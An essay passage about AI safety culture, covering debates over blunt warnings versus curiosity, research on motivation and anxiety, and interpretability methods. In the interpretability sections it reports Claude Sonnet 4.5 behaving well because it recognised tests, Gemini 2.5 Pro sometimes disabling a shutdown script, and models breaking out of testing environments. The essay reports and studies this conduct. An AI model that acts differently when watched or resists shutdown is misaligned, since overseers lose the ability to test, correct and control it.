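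Coxon's sacrifice is evidence only that he believes what he says. The details of his account help more in judging whether he is right. He had spent three years researching how to train models at the two companies. He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were caught in a race. He also told Mills that he feared Anthropic would compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he had not seen it do so. Someone who only wanted to damage the company, or to tell the most dramatic story, would probably have left out that last part.

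Hubinger and another senior Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, backed Coxon publicly while keeping their jobs. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Neither gave up any pay, but Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is awkward for a company preparing to sell shares. If people trusted only those who resign, safety researchers would have to choose between doing useful work inside a company and being believed when they give warnings.

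Politicians may focus more on the number of warnings than on what each one adds. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists from the leading companies had to warn the public before Congress regulated the industry. She should worry more if ten engineers have each seen a different failure than if ten have read the same post.

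### The case for courage

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks worried people do harm by being timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners pick up on how a speaker feels about a belief. They treat extinction as embarrassing when the speaker seems embarrassed to mention it, and are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker talks about it as an obvious and serious threat. By courage he means stating the real worry plainly, which a person can do politely and without claiming certainty.

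Soares describes urging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought the process could start in as little as three years.

Soares also blames timidity for the California governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill should have been milder, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He thinks the mistake was natural, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for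 annual reports. He admits that he and the drafter both read the veto as support for what they already thought.

Soares regards the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, as better evidence. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for a comment, and five praised the book strongly. But most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. Soares discloses this, and also that he wants readers to order the book.

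Several readers were unconvinced. One said the dinner showed which beliefs this official shared, not that a bold manner persuades people. This reader also thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved, which is how Jasmine Sun explains the change she saw there in 2026. Another warned against acting as if a belief were obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend. A supporter of the essay said they had met fierce resistance to the word "extinction" while drafting a report in 2023, so plain speech may have become wise only later.

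One reader raised a more basic problem. Someone who puts the risk nearer 25 per cent than 90 may fear that a badly run campaign to stop AI would make things worse. The reader compared such a campaign to the Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's rule was ridiculous and should stop. His rule did end, but the leftists didn't get the government they had hoped for. Someone with this fear can't honestly tell a senator just that the race should stop. To speak plainly, they have to say what kind of stop they mean.

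Cautious language can still mislead readers about how worried someone is. When the philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book, some readers complained of a "missing mood" because he didn't sound alarmed. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he expressed some sympathy with this complaint and said he was very happy to call the current situation crazy. Readers who had assumed from his tone that he was calm about the situation were wrong. But once people expect writers to sound alarmed, some will do so even when they aren't.

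Soares's advice conflicts here with the worry about dilution. He wants many more people to give blunt warnings and to admire those who do. If he succeeds, people who have barely studied the subject will give blunt warnings too, and listeners will find it harder to tell who knows what they are talking about. Soares might well accept that, because his main aim is to get politicians to discuss extinction.

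But both he and the people who complain about dilution have reason to dislike vague warnings. The guest who brought up Iranian nuclear material told the official almost nothing about their real fears, and someone who had never heard of superintelligence could have said the same. If the guest had said that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that companies should stop trying to build it, the official could at least have asked why.

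## Why might curiosity make for better safety research?

Nate Soares wants people who fear AI to say so bluntly. But a community where everybody talks bluntly about extinction could be a gloomy place to work, and some of its members think the research would suffer. They want more people to study the dangers of AI because they find the subject fascinating.

### Two futures for AI safety

Richard Ngo made this case in 2023, in the same argument about a pause in which he complained that people were signalling pessimism. He imagined two ways the AI safety community might develop. In the first, its members know more about the most advanced AI models than anyone else. The most capable young researchers come to its events to "nerd out" about the models, as programmers did in the early days of hacker culture. They build demos at hackathons, use AI to speed up their own research, and experiment with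 the models often enough to get a feel for how they work. When the public eventually demands regulation, the community has plenty of competent people to staff the new institutions.

In the second, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement as Ngo sees it, reaching more people but putting off many of the most competent. Somebody calls a visiting machine learning researcher "worse than Hitler", which Ngo said had happened to a friend of his. Members exaggerate the dangers of existing models to win public support, and assume that anyone who isn't depressed doesn't take the problem seriously. They obstruct useful alignment research because it might also speed up AI, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The regulations they win are full of loopholes because they cared more about making a big statement than about the details.

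Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both pictures. He thought the community of 2023 wasn't close to either. Its members did enjoy puzzles, but these were more often about decision theory, the formal study of how to choose, than about real AI models. He added the note about his job at OpenAI after a suggestion from a reader, who remembered feeling much more positive about advertising after joining Google and growing cynical again after leaving.

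Ngo's scenarios combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others. Fascinating problems might attract better researchers, interest might help those researchers do better work, and a group that enjoys its work might judge the danger more accurately than a frightened one.

Several readers objected to the comparison. One called it a false choice, because the community could accept whatever the activists are right about and reject the rest. Another told a reversed story, in which the fascinated researchers make steady progress that comes too late, or attract talented people who end up making AI more powerful, while the activists build a broad coalition and get new laws and international agreements. This version is about as believable as Ngo's, so neither is much use as evidence.

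Ngo accepted that he was appealing to intuition. He thought people in the community disagreed more about culture than about policy, and said that he too would like AI development to go more slowly. But he replied that the reversed story was about what the two groups achieve, whereas he was also concerned about how membership affects people's thinking. Climate campaigners had done well at getting money for renewable energy, but he argued that alignment research is less limited by money and that its progress is harder to measure. A community that traded some of its understanding for political influence might therefore make a worse bargain than the climate movement did.

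A former organiser of Fridays for Future, the youth climate protests, didn't recognise the hostile movement Ngo described. In the organiser's experience, activists and scientists supported each other, and the protesters constantly told people to listen to the science. Campaigners had also helped get solar research funded. The organiser admitted that many activists' opposition to nuclear power had been embarrassing. Ngo agreed that the movement had done a lot for renewables, but was less sure that this outweighed the harm of blocking nuclear plants.

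The organiser also doubted that AI safety researchers were unusually familiar with the models, since open-source developers experiment with them just as much. Ngo answered that he was describing what the community might become. But the objection exposes a gap in his first scenario, because many people are already curious about what AI models can do, and a safety community would have to be curious specifically about how they fail.

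Another reader pointed out that a future can sound depressing and still be the right one to aim for. They also thought advocacy could be fun, and "full of its own fascinating logistical and intellectual questions". If so, Ngo's argument supports making advocacy more enjoyable rather than choosing research over it. Ngo didn't really dispute this. He said he was open to the argument that a gloomy environment leads to better policy work, but thought that groups too often become gloomier than they can sustain.

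### Problems that scientists should have loved

David Krueger was surprised that curiosity drew so few AI researchers to alignment, because alignment raises new and fundamental problems of the kind scientists usually love. He writes that the rest of the field seems short of such problems. A simple example from alignment is the agent that ignored the coin and went to the coin's old spot. It had behaved perfectly in training, so how could anyone have known that it had learned to go to a place rather than fetch a coin?

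Most researchers came to alignment for its practical uses instead, which influenced the problems they worked on. They tried to make existing kinds of AI behave better, and many fundamental questions remained unanswered. A popular method was reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict which answers people will like and use its predictions to train another. Krueger had done early work on the method, and when he and his colleagues wrote a research agenda about it, he insisted that they acknowledge that it does little to show that the resulting system can be trusted. He came to fear a "ditch of danger", in which AI behaves well enough to be very useful but not well enough to be safe.

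A company has a reason to stop improving a model's behaviour once its customers are satisfied. Researchers who want to know why a method works have a reason to continue, but so do researchers who fear extinction, such as Krueger himself. His account therefore supports curiosity over commercial motives better than it supports curiosity over fear.

The problems in AI safety existed for years and few scientists worked on them, which counts against the claim that fascinating problems attract good people. Ridicule may have kept some scientists away, in which case curiosity should attract more people now that the subject is respectable. Others may have found the questions too vague to work on, and they would still need somebody to turn a worry about superintelligence into a problem they could make progress on in a year. Training programmes could find out more by asking applicants what first drew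 them to the subject and checking several years later who had done good research.

### Interest and the quality of work

Ngo thinks people can "actually figure stuff out" much more easily when a problem viscerally interests them. Psychologists have tested related ideas, but none of the psychological studies described here involved AI safety researchers.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined results from 183 samples, totalling 212,468 people, in schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. Intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake, such as for enjoyment, had an overall correlation of 0.26 with performance. The correlation was 0.35 for the quality of people's work and 0.26 for the quantity, such as the number of boxes somebody puts together.

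A correlation of 0.35 is useful but far from decisive. If interest and quality both follow a bell curve, someone with above-average interest has about a 61 per cent chance of producing above-average work, compared with 39 per cent for someone with below-average interest. A research group that hired only the most fascinated applicants would still produce a lot of mediocre research.

Cerasoli and colleagues had expected a stronger link with quality, because work judged by its quality tends to be more complex and demand more personal investment. Alignment research is much more like this than like assembling boxes. The researchers also found that intrinsic motivation mattered less when rewards depended directly on performance. A salesperson on commission has a reason to make the next call even if it is boring, while a salaried researcher with two years to work on a vague problem may depend more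 on being interested.

Cerasoli and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run the other way. One sample also supplied more than half of all the people, but the figure for quality comes from 34 other samples, which together included 8,926 people.

A more important limitation for the curiosity claim is that the meta-analysis compared people with more and less interest in a task, not interested people with worried ones. A researcher who works on alignment to prevent a catastrophe wants a result, so this motive isn't intrinsic in the psychologists' sense. But it is also very different from wanting a bonus or a good grade, and the same researcher may love the problem too. The findings give some support to adding curiosity to worry, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if curiosity replaced it.

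Curiosity is also narrower than enjoyment, and not always pleasant. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes it as a form of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in what they know. The theory was meant to explain why curiosity is intense and short-lived, and why the answer often disappoints. In experiments, people have paid money and even risked electric shocks for information that had no practical use. A review by Noordewier (2020) distinguishes the wish to end uncertainty from the wish to discover something new, and how curiosity feels depends on which is stronger.

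So a researcher may badly want to know why a model deceived its testers and still be miserable while finding out. Loewenstein's theory also suggests how to interest newcomers. They are more likely to become curious if they watch the agent ignore the coin and wonder what it was trying to do than if they hear only that AI may kill everyone. That conclusion is alarming, but it may not make them notice any gap in their knowledge.

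### Fear and judgement

Some people in the community think that fear also makes its members worse at judging the danger. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, an essay by an optimist about alignment, starts with a milder complaint about extreme pessimists. The writer will assume a 25 per cent chance of doom for the sake of discussion, but can't *feel* that the world is doomed without believing it. Someone in that position needs others to take the problem seriously and act on it. The writer argues that extreme pessimists make this harder, because people already hear about too many crises and sensibly ignore any that nobody can prevent. If the chance of doom is above 95 per cent whatever anyone does, they may as well enjoy the time they have left.

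The essay lists about twenty hopeful ideas, from government regulation to unplugging the AI. It argues that pessimists had to rebut these ideas to convince optimists that there was a problem, and in doing so persuaded themselves that none of the ideas could work.

One reader remembered it differently, writing that the pessimists had hoped the ideas would work but had concluded, after examining them, that they only looked promising. Another pointed out that telling a researcher an approach is hopeless can help, because the researcher can then try a better one. Trying many approaches at once may work if alignment is five times as hard as people hope, but if it is 100,000 times as hard, researchers will have to choose their approaches much more carefully.

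The same reader saw that harsh criticism can do harm. The critic may be wrong, or may stop work on a bad idea that would have led to a good one, and a few discouraged researchers may give up. The reader suggested that people have a way to signal that they are only brainstorming, so that nobody rejects their ideas too early. Researchers could then play with an unlikely idea without having to pretend that it was promising.

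*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) takes the argument about fear further. Its writer, Valentine, has been part of the wider rationalist community since 2011 and thinks that AI poses a real danger, but suspects that some of the community's dread comes from elsewhere, perhaps from distress in infancy that people can't remember. In Valentine's view, people who feel this dread confirm each other's sense of horror when they meet, which makes everything seem worse. A friend compared the effect to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine proposed that if things felt much the same in January 2028 as they did in mid-2025, the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom.

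Valentine wasn't attached to the theory about infancy, which is speculation. Valentine's broader suggestion was that frightening ideas spread partly because they are frightening, which could happen even if everyone involved is sane and careful. Suppose ten people put the risk of catastrophe at 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, an average of 20. If their friends pass on only the four highest figures, a newcomer will hear an average of 35.

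Something like this may have happened with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI advances extremely fast. Many readers seem to have concluded that people in AI safety expected superhuman AI in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, replied to Valentine that a footnote on the front page had given the team's median forecasts, which were somewhat later. Another participant agreed that the earliest forecasts get too much attention, but thought some of it was justified because people would have to act now to prevent a disaster that could come very soon, and would have more time to prepare for a later one.

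Other readers thought Valentine was asking the wrong question. One recalled that people also told the worried to calm down at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they were wrong because the virus was real. Another objected that the theory was too close to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are wrong. A third wrote that the danger of building superintelligence without reliable ways to control it doesn't depend on whether Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio "were held as a baby".

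Some people object that a frightening belief may be correct. They are right, and Valentine didn't deny it. Valentine replied that somebody in a burning building can have a panic attack. Proving that the building is on fire doesn't relieve the panic, which makes it harder to get out. That is a fair point about how people behave in danger. But it doesn't show that the AI safety community is panicking, and anyone who dislikes the community's arguments could use the same theory to ignore them.

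Readers suggested ways to check. One proposed using a standard mood questionnaire or heart rate measurements to see whether people feel worse after becoming convinced that AI is an existential risk. If people who took up exercise or meditation also became less convinced, that would suggest that their mood had influenced their beliefs. Another reader compared how much attention a topic gets with how much it matters for reducing the risk. This reader thought that forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are exciting but get more attention than their importance warrants, while research into how models work internally is important but stirs few emotions. The reader therefore guessed that emotion was driving most of the people involved, but that a separate group was thinking mainly about strategy.

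Valentine's test has become hard to use. Since mid-2025, AI has advanced quickly, and models have broken out of their testing environments and into real systems. If people in AI safety are more alarmed in January 2028 than when Valentine wrote, these developments will be enough to explain why, without a psychological theory.

### Stamina and attention

Even if the fear is justified, it may wear people out. Valentine argues that alarm is useful in a burning house, because everyone has to get out at once, but that people who stay frightened in a house sinking into quicksand over decades will end up exhausted and still sinking.

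A participant in the same discussion had worked hard on their own projects since about 2015, sometimes for 70 hours a week, and expected to work about as hard whether powerful AI came five years sooner or fifteen years later. They said there was so much they wanted to build. Another participant warned that they themselves had said similar things before burning out. A third thought that burnout comes less from long hours than from effort that stops feeling rewarding. If that is right, enjoying the daily work should help, because a safety researcher may never be able to see that the risk of extinction has fallen. But the discussion included only a few people who were still in the field, and those who had burned out and left were less likely to take part.

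The evidence is better on how anxiety affects thinking in the short term. Eysenck (2007) describes how worrying thoughts take up some of the limited attention that people need for working memory, the small amount of information they can hold in mind while they think. *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention* (Spalding and Nicholls, 2021) cites a meta-analysis by Moran that found consistent effects on verbal and spatial working memory. It found no such effect on purely visual working memory, which few studies had examined.

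*A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* (Shi, Sharpe and Abbott, 2019) combined 58 studies with a total of 8,292 people. Very anxious people scored 0.58 standard deviations lower on control over their attention than calmer people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the anxious group did worse than about 72 per cent of the calmer group. Anxious people had more trouble ignoring distractions and switching between tasks, and the difference was larger when a task was mentally demanding.

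These deficits were in efficiency (how much time or effort people needed) rather than effectiveness (how well they did in the end). An anxious researcher might therefore reach the same result as a calm one but take longer or find it more tiring. That would still be a serious problem if there is little time left to solve alignment. The studies tested attention, not judgement, so they are not evidence that anxious people overestimate the risk from AI.

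A person can also think the risk is high without being anxious. One of Valentine's readers thought catastrophe before 2030 was quite plausible but reported not feeling particularly scared, apart from some stress whenever OpenAI did something attention-grabbing. The research on anxiety has little bearing on someone like this. It applies better to a colleague who lies awake worrying, even if that colleague thinks the risk is much lower.

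### Curiosity about unwelcome evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, put curiosity first in his 2006 list of twelve virtues of rationality. He thought it was pointless to ask a question without really wanting to know the answer. A safety researcher who was curious in this sense would want to know about a result that made the danger from AI look smaller, even after spending years warning people about that danger.

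Dan Kahan of Yale University and four colleagues found some evidence that curious people are more open to such results. In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017), they studied the tendency to seek out science for personal pleasure. They measured it partly by recording how engaged people were by excerpts from science videos, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Curiosity About Science Helps to Offset Political Biases*. Americans who know more about science tend to be more divided along party lines over questions such as global warming, but the division was smaller among people who were more curious about science.

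To find out why, the researchers showed people two headlines about climate change and asked them to pick the story that interested them more. One story supported the view that humans are warming the planet, and the other cast doubt on it. The researchers also varied which one sounded surprising, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*.

| | Story supporting human-caused warming | Story casting doubt on it |
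|---|---|---|
| First version | Surprising: Arctic ice is melting faster than expected | Familiar: more evidence that warming has slowed |
| Second version | Familiar: more evidence linking warming to extreme weather | Surprising: ice is increasing in Antarctica |

People with little curiosity mostly picked the story that suited their politics, while curious people tended to pick the surprising one, even when it went against their politics. Moderately curious people were 32 percentage points more likely than moderately incurious ones to choose a story that challenged their side, with a margin of error of plus or minus 19 points. A chart in Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth* lists 750 participants.

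If AI safety researchers behave in the same way, a curious one who expects disaster should be keener than an incurious one to read a study in which a model turned out to be safer than expected. But choosing to read a story doesn't mean changing one's mind afterwards. Curious people also seem to have chosen stories because they were surprising, which wouldn't help with an objection that everybody has heard before. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued for years that catastrophe is very unlikely, and a worried researcher looking for something new might skip his next article even if LeCun is right.

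People also seek information about things they like thinking about and avoid it about things they don't, according to *The demand for and avoidance of information*. A researcher who finds extinction purely dreadful may therefore put off reading about how it could happen, while one who enjoys the puzzle may keep reading. But some people may enjoy thinking about the disaster itself. Valentine has the impression that some of those who talk about doom are "excited and transfixed by the horror". Their curiosity could lead them to study every new way the world might end and take much less interest in evidence that it won't.

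## Can fascination lead researchers astray?

Richard Ngo's hopeful picture of a community that enjoys studying AI models depends on its members being fascinated by the right things. They might instead build something dangerous because it is interesting, lose interest in the people it affects, or spend years on enjoyable puzzles that make nobody safer.

### "Technically sweet"

In 1954 the United States Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, was a security risk. His questioners asked why he had opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but later accepted it. He answered that the 1949 design was "a tortured thing", so people could still argue that they didn't want such a bomb, but the 1951 design was "technically so sweet" that they couldn't argue about it. When scientists see something technically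 sweet, he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He thought this had also happened with the atomic bomb.

Oppenheimer was defending himself before a hostile panel, and curiosity was never the only motive for building the atomic bomb. The project began because physicists feared Nazi Germany might build one first. Joseph Rotblat joined for that reason and left late in 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. He later wrote that the reason colleagues most often gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Curiosity therefore helped keep the project going after the fear that started it had gone.

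Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He had stopped doing so by the time he left Google in 2023, according to the New York Times.

The remark may apply even to safety researchers who are trying to understand AI rather than make it more powerful, because people who understand a system better can often build a better one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, against the charge that it has done little to improve AI. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to find an image classifier that beat the best one at the time. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better versions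 of a rival kind of model.

The essay presents these as successes, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would also see harm in them. It is hard to tell in advance which discoveries will speed up AI, and a researcher who only wants to know how a network works has no particular reason to ask. A worried researcher is more likely to check whether a method improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends.

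### More interested in machines than in people

Jasmine Sun told Qureshi about a man at a conference workshop who complained that everybody there was worried about what would happen to humans after artificial general intelligence arrived. He was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs would deserve a future more than people do.

On a walk with Sun, another influential person in AI suggested that once machines did all the work, people might spend their days in virtual reality headsets watching entertainment made to suit them. Sun asked whether that was the world we want. He replied that he was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

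Only the second man clearly supports the case against curiosity. The first had a moral view about who deserves to be in charge, which someone could hold without being curious about AI. Sun thinks some people become indifferent to human control because of moral beliefs like his, and others because they find a world run by machines a more interesting thought experiment. She doesn't think this indifference is common inside the AI companies. Two conversations also can't show that fascination causes it, since people who care little about humanity may be more likely to go into AI.

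Sun is worried anyway, because so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal tastes could affect everyone. She also finds it hard to see how people can agree on safety policy if some prominent figures don't accept that humans should stay in control. A doctor can be fascinated by tumours and still want the patient to live, but a safety researcher like the man on the walk might do excellent work on how AI systems behave without caring much what the systems do to people.

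### Full understanding or useful understanding

Most safety researchers care what happens to people, but they can still choose the wrong puzzle. Interpretability is a good place to look for this mistake because its puzzles are attractive and many talented people work on them. Training a language model produces billions of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what each of them does. The most ambitious researchers hoped to reverse-engineer the whole network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that this branch grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. These researchers didn't choose it only for fun. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 what would reduce existential risk the most, mechanistic interpretability was among the directions that excited them most.

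In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why their team at Google DeepMind had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into features that each ideally stand for one concept. It found versions that reproduced the original activity more accurately, but couldn't say how accurate they needed to be or what a smaller error was good for. It learned more by trying to use the features. For example, its prediction that a classifier built on them would work better on unfamiliar data was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

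Nanda and colleagues contrast this with a case from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, subtracted it and reran the tests. This time the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The subtraction may have caused some of the misbehaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt it.

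They therefore judge a project by its progress on a "proxy task", a task that researchers can measure today and that stands in for something that matters to safety. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. Proxy tasks can mislead people too. A lie detector that flags a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and miss real deception.

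Nanda and colleagues also think interpretability researchers, themselves included, are too fond of sophisticated techniques. In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They began with the easiest method, reading the model's written reasoning, which showed confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

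Nanda and colleagues call curiosity "a double-edged sword", because an idea can be satisfying without being true or important. They say researchers may still explore, but should study modern models, since tiny or artificial ones may have quirks that don't matter elsewhere, and should set a deadline in advance. Nanda's team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Until the deadline, researchers can follow their curiosity freely if they stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything. They then have to show that what they learned helps with some proxy task, which they may choose after exploring. If they can't, they get one extension, also with a deadline. Nanda and colleagues would relax these rules for Lindsey's team, which experiments with a model until the team understands what is going on and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. They don't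 expect this exception to apply to many of their readers.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A programmer can look for a bug by having the program print messages as it runs, but a debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks a deep understanding of a network would help in the same way, especially if a model was only pretending to be aligned. Future AI may also be very different from today's, and a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time. People who know why a fix works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

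Like the pragmatists, Gao wants measurable progress, but wants to measure understanding itself. If researchers think they know what part of a model does, they can replace that part's real activity with the activity their explanation predicts and see whether the model works as well as before. If they think they have found a circuit, a small set of parts that produces some behaviour, they can disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains.

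Gao admits that all existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones, on which they have made progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this in new models it had trained to be easier to understand, so the two results are hard to compare.

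One reader replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because the world is very detailed and the model has absorbed much of that detail. If Gao would settle for a good partial understanding, the reader didn't see why anyone should call that goal ambitious rather than pragmatic.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Gao thinks that open-ended exploration is unusually good at producing breakthroughs, but that a field also needs feedback. Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected work and want some people to do it, but they think too many already do because researchers enjoy it. However, they find it hard to tell how many people take the ambitious approach.

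Whether a two-week limit is wise depends on how quickly good ideas show promise. Suppose one idea in 20 is good. A researcher who spends six months on each idea tries two a year and finds a good one about every ten years. With a two-week limit, the researcher tries 26 a year, of which 1.3 are good on average. If 60 per cent of good ideas show promise within two weeks, the researcher spots about three every four years, leaving aside the time it takes to follow them up. If only 5 per cent do, the researcher spots one about every 15 years. In this example, spending six months on each idea is better only if fewer than about 8 per cent of good ideas show promise within two weeks, but the most important ideas may take the longest to do so.

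Ngo argued for patience in a comment on the essay by Nanda and colleagues. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. A critic answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Another reader agreed that curiosity drives important science, but asked whether it wasn't also "what got humanity into its current mess", since it had driven AI research for decades before money and power took over. Ngo replied that the early researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aside during the rise of deep learning to pursue results that were easier to measure. He conceded that this explanation was easy to come up with after the fact.

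Curiosity may not be the main reason so many people chose mechanistic interpretability. A long-standing sceptic of the approach blamed a "genius worship culture" around one of its founders. If the sceptic is right, the field had a problem with status, which deadlines on exploration would do little to fix.

### What exploration has found since

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because the network's own neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. A neuron is a small computing unit that becomes more or less active depending on the input. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

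In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread the evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the circuit that introduced superposition and has now spent many months re-examining neurons and circuits. The neuron for cats and cars seems to respond to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

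Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had contained almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. The new version had the same size and training data but used existing design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. In its last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things together.

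In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Much of the apparent confusion in what neurons respond to seems to come from how they develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

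The 90 per cent figure is rough, since it depends on how much weak activity researchers include and what they count as one job. Cammarata gives it mainly because early reviewers felt lost without a number. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings.

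Other work gives the hunch some support. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a companion paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each piece of text to a few specialised "experts". When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts' neurons, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, and another model used these to tell text that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

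In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a different method to test the old objections to studying neurons. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, and checked their ideas by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John".

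In the cases researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

This differs from Cammarata's claim. A neuron that added one concept in a text about cooking and an unrelated one in a text about football would pass the test of adding only one concept at a time, but it wouldn't have a single main job.

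People may also understand every neuron in a model and still not understand the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, someone would need more than three days to read the descriptions of those the largest model uses for a single token.

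Pragmatists would ask how these neurons can be used. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The most worrying result was that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

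One of the tools Shone and Dunlap used to interpret what neurons add to the output came from a broad scientific question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which of a model's internal states it can put into words, and compared these with the thoughts that people are conscious of. To find out, they developed a way to read which concepts a model is ready to express.

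Exploratory work has produced at least modest results, and Cammarata might have had trouble defending many months of it at a two-week check. But researchers seldom write long essays about explorations that find nothing, so we mostly hear about projects like Cammarata's that found something. Fascination may also have helped create the problem, because if Cammarata is right, the field spent years building clever tools to untangle networks that weren't very tangled.

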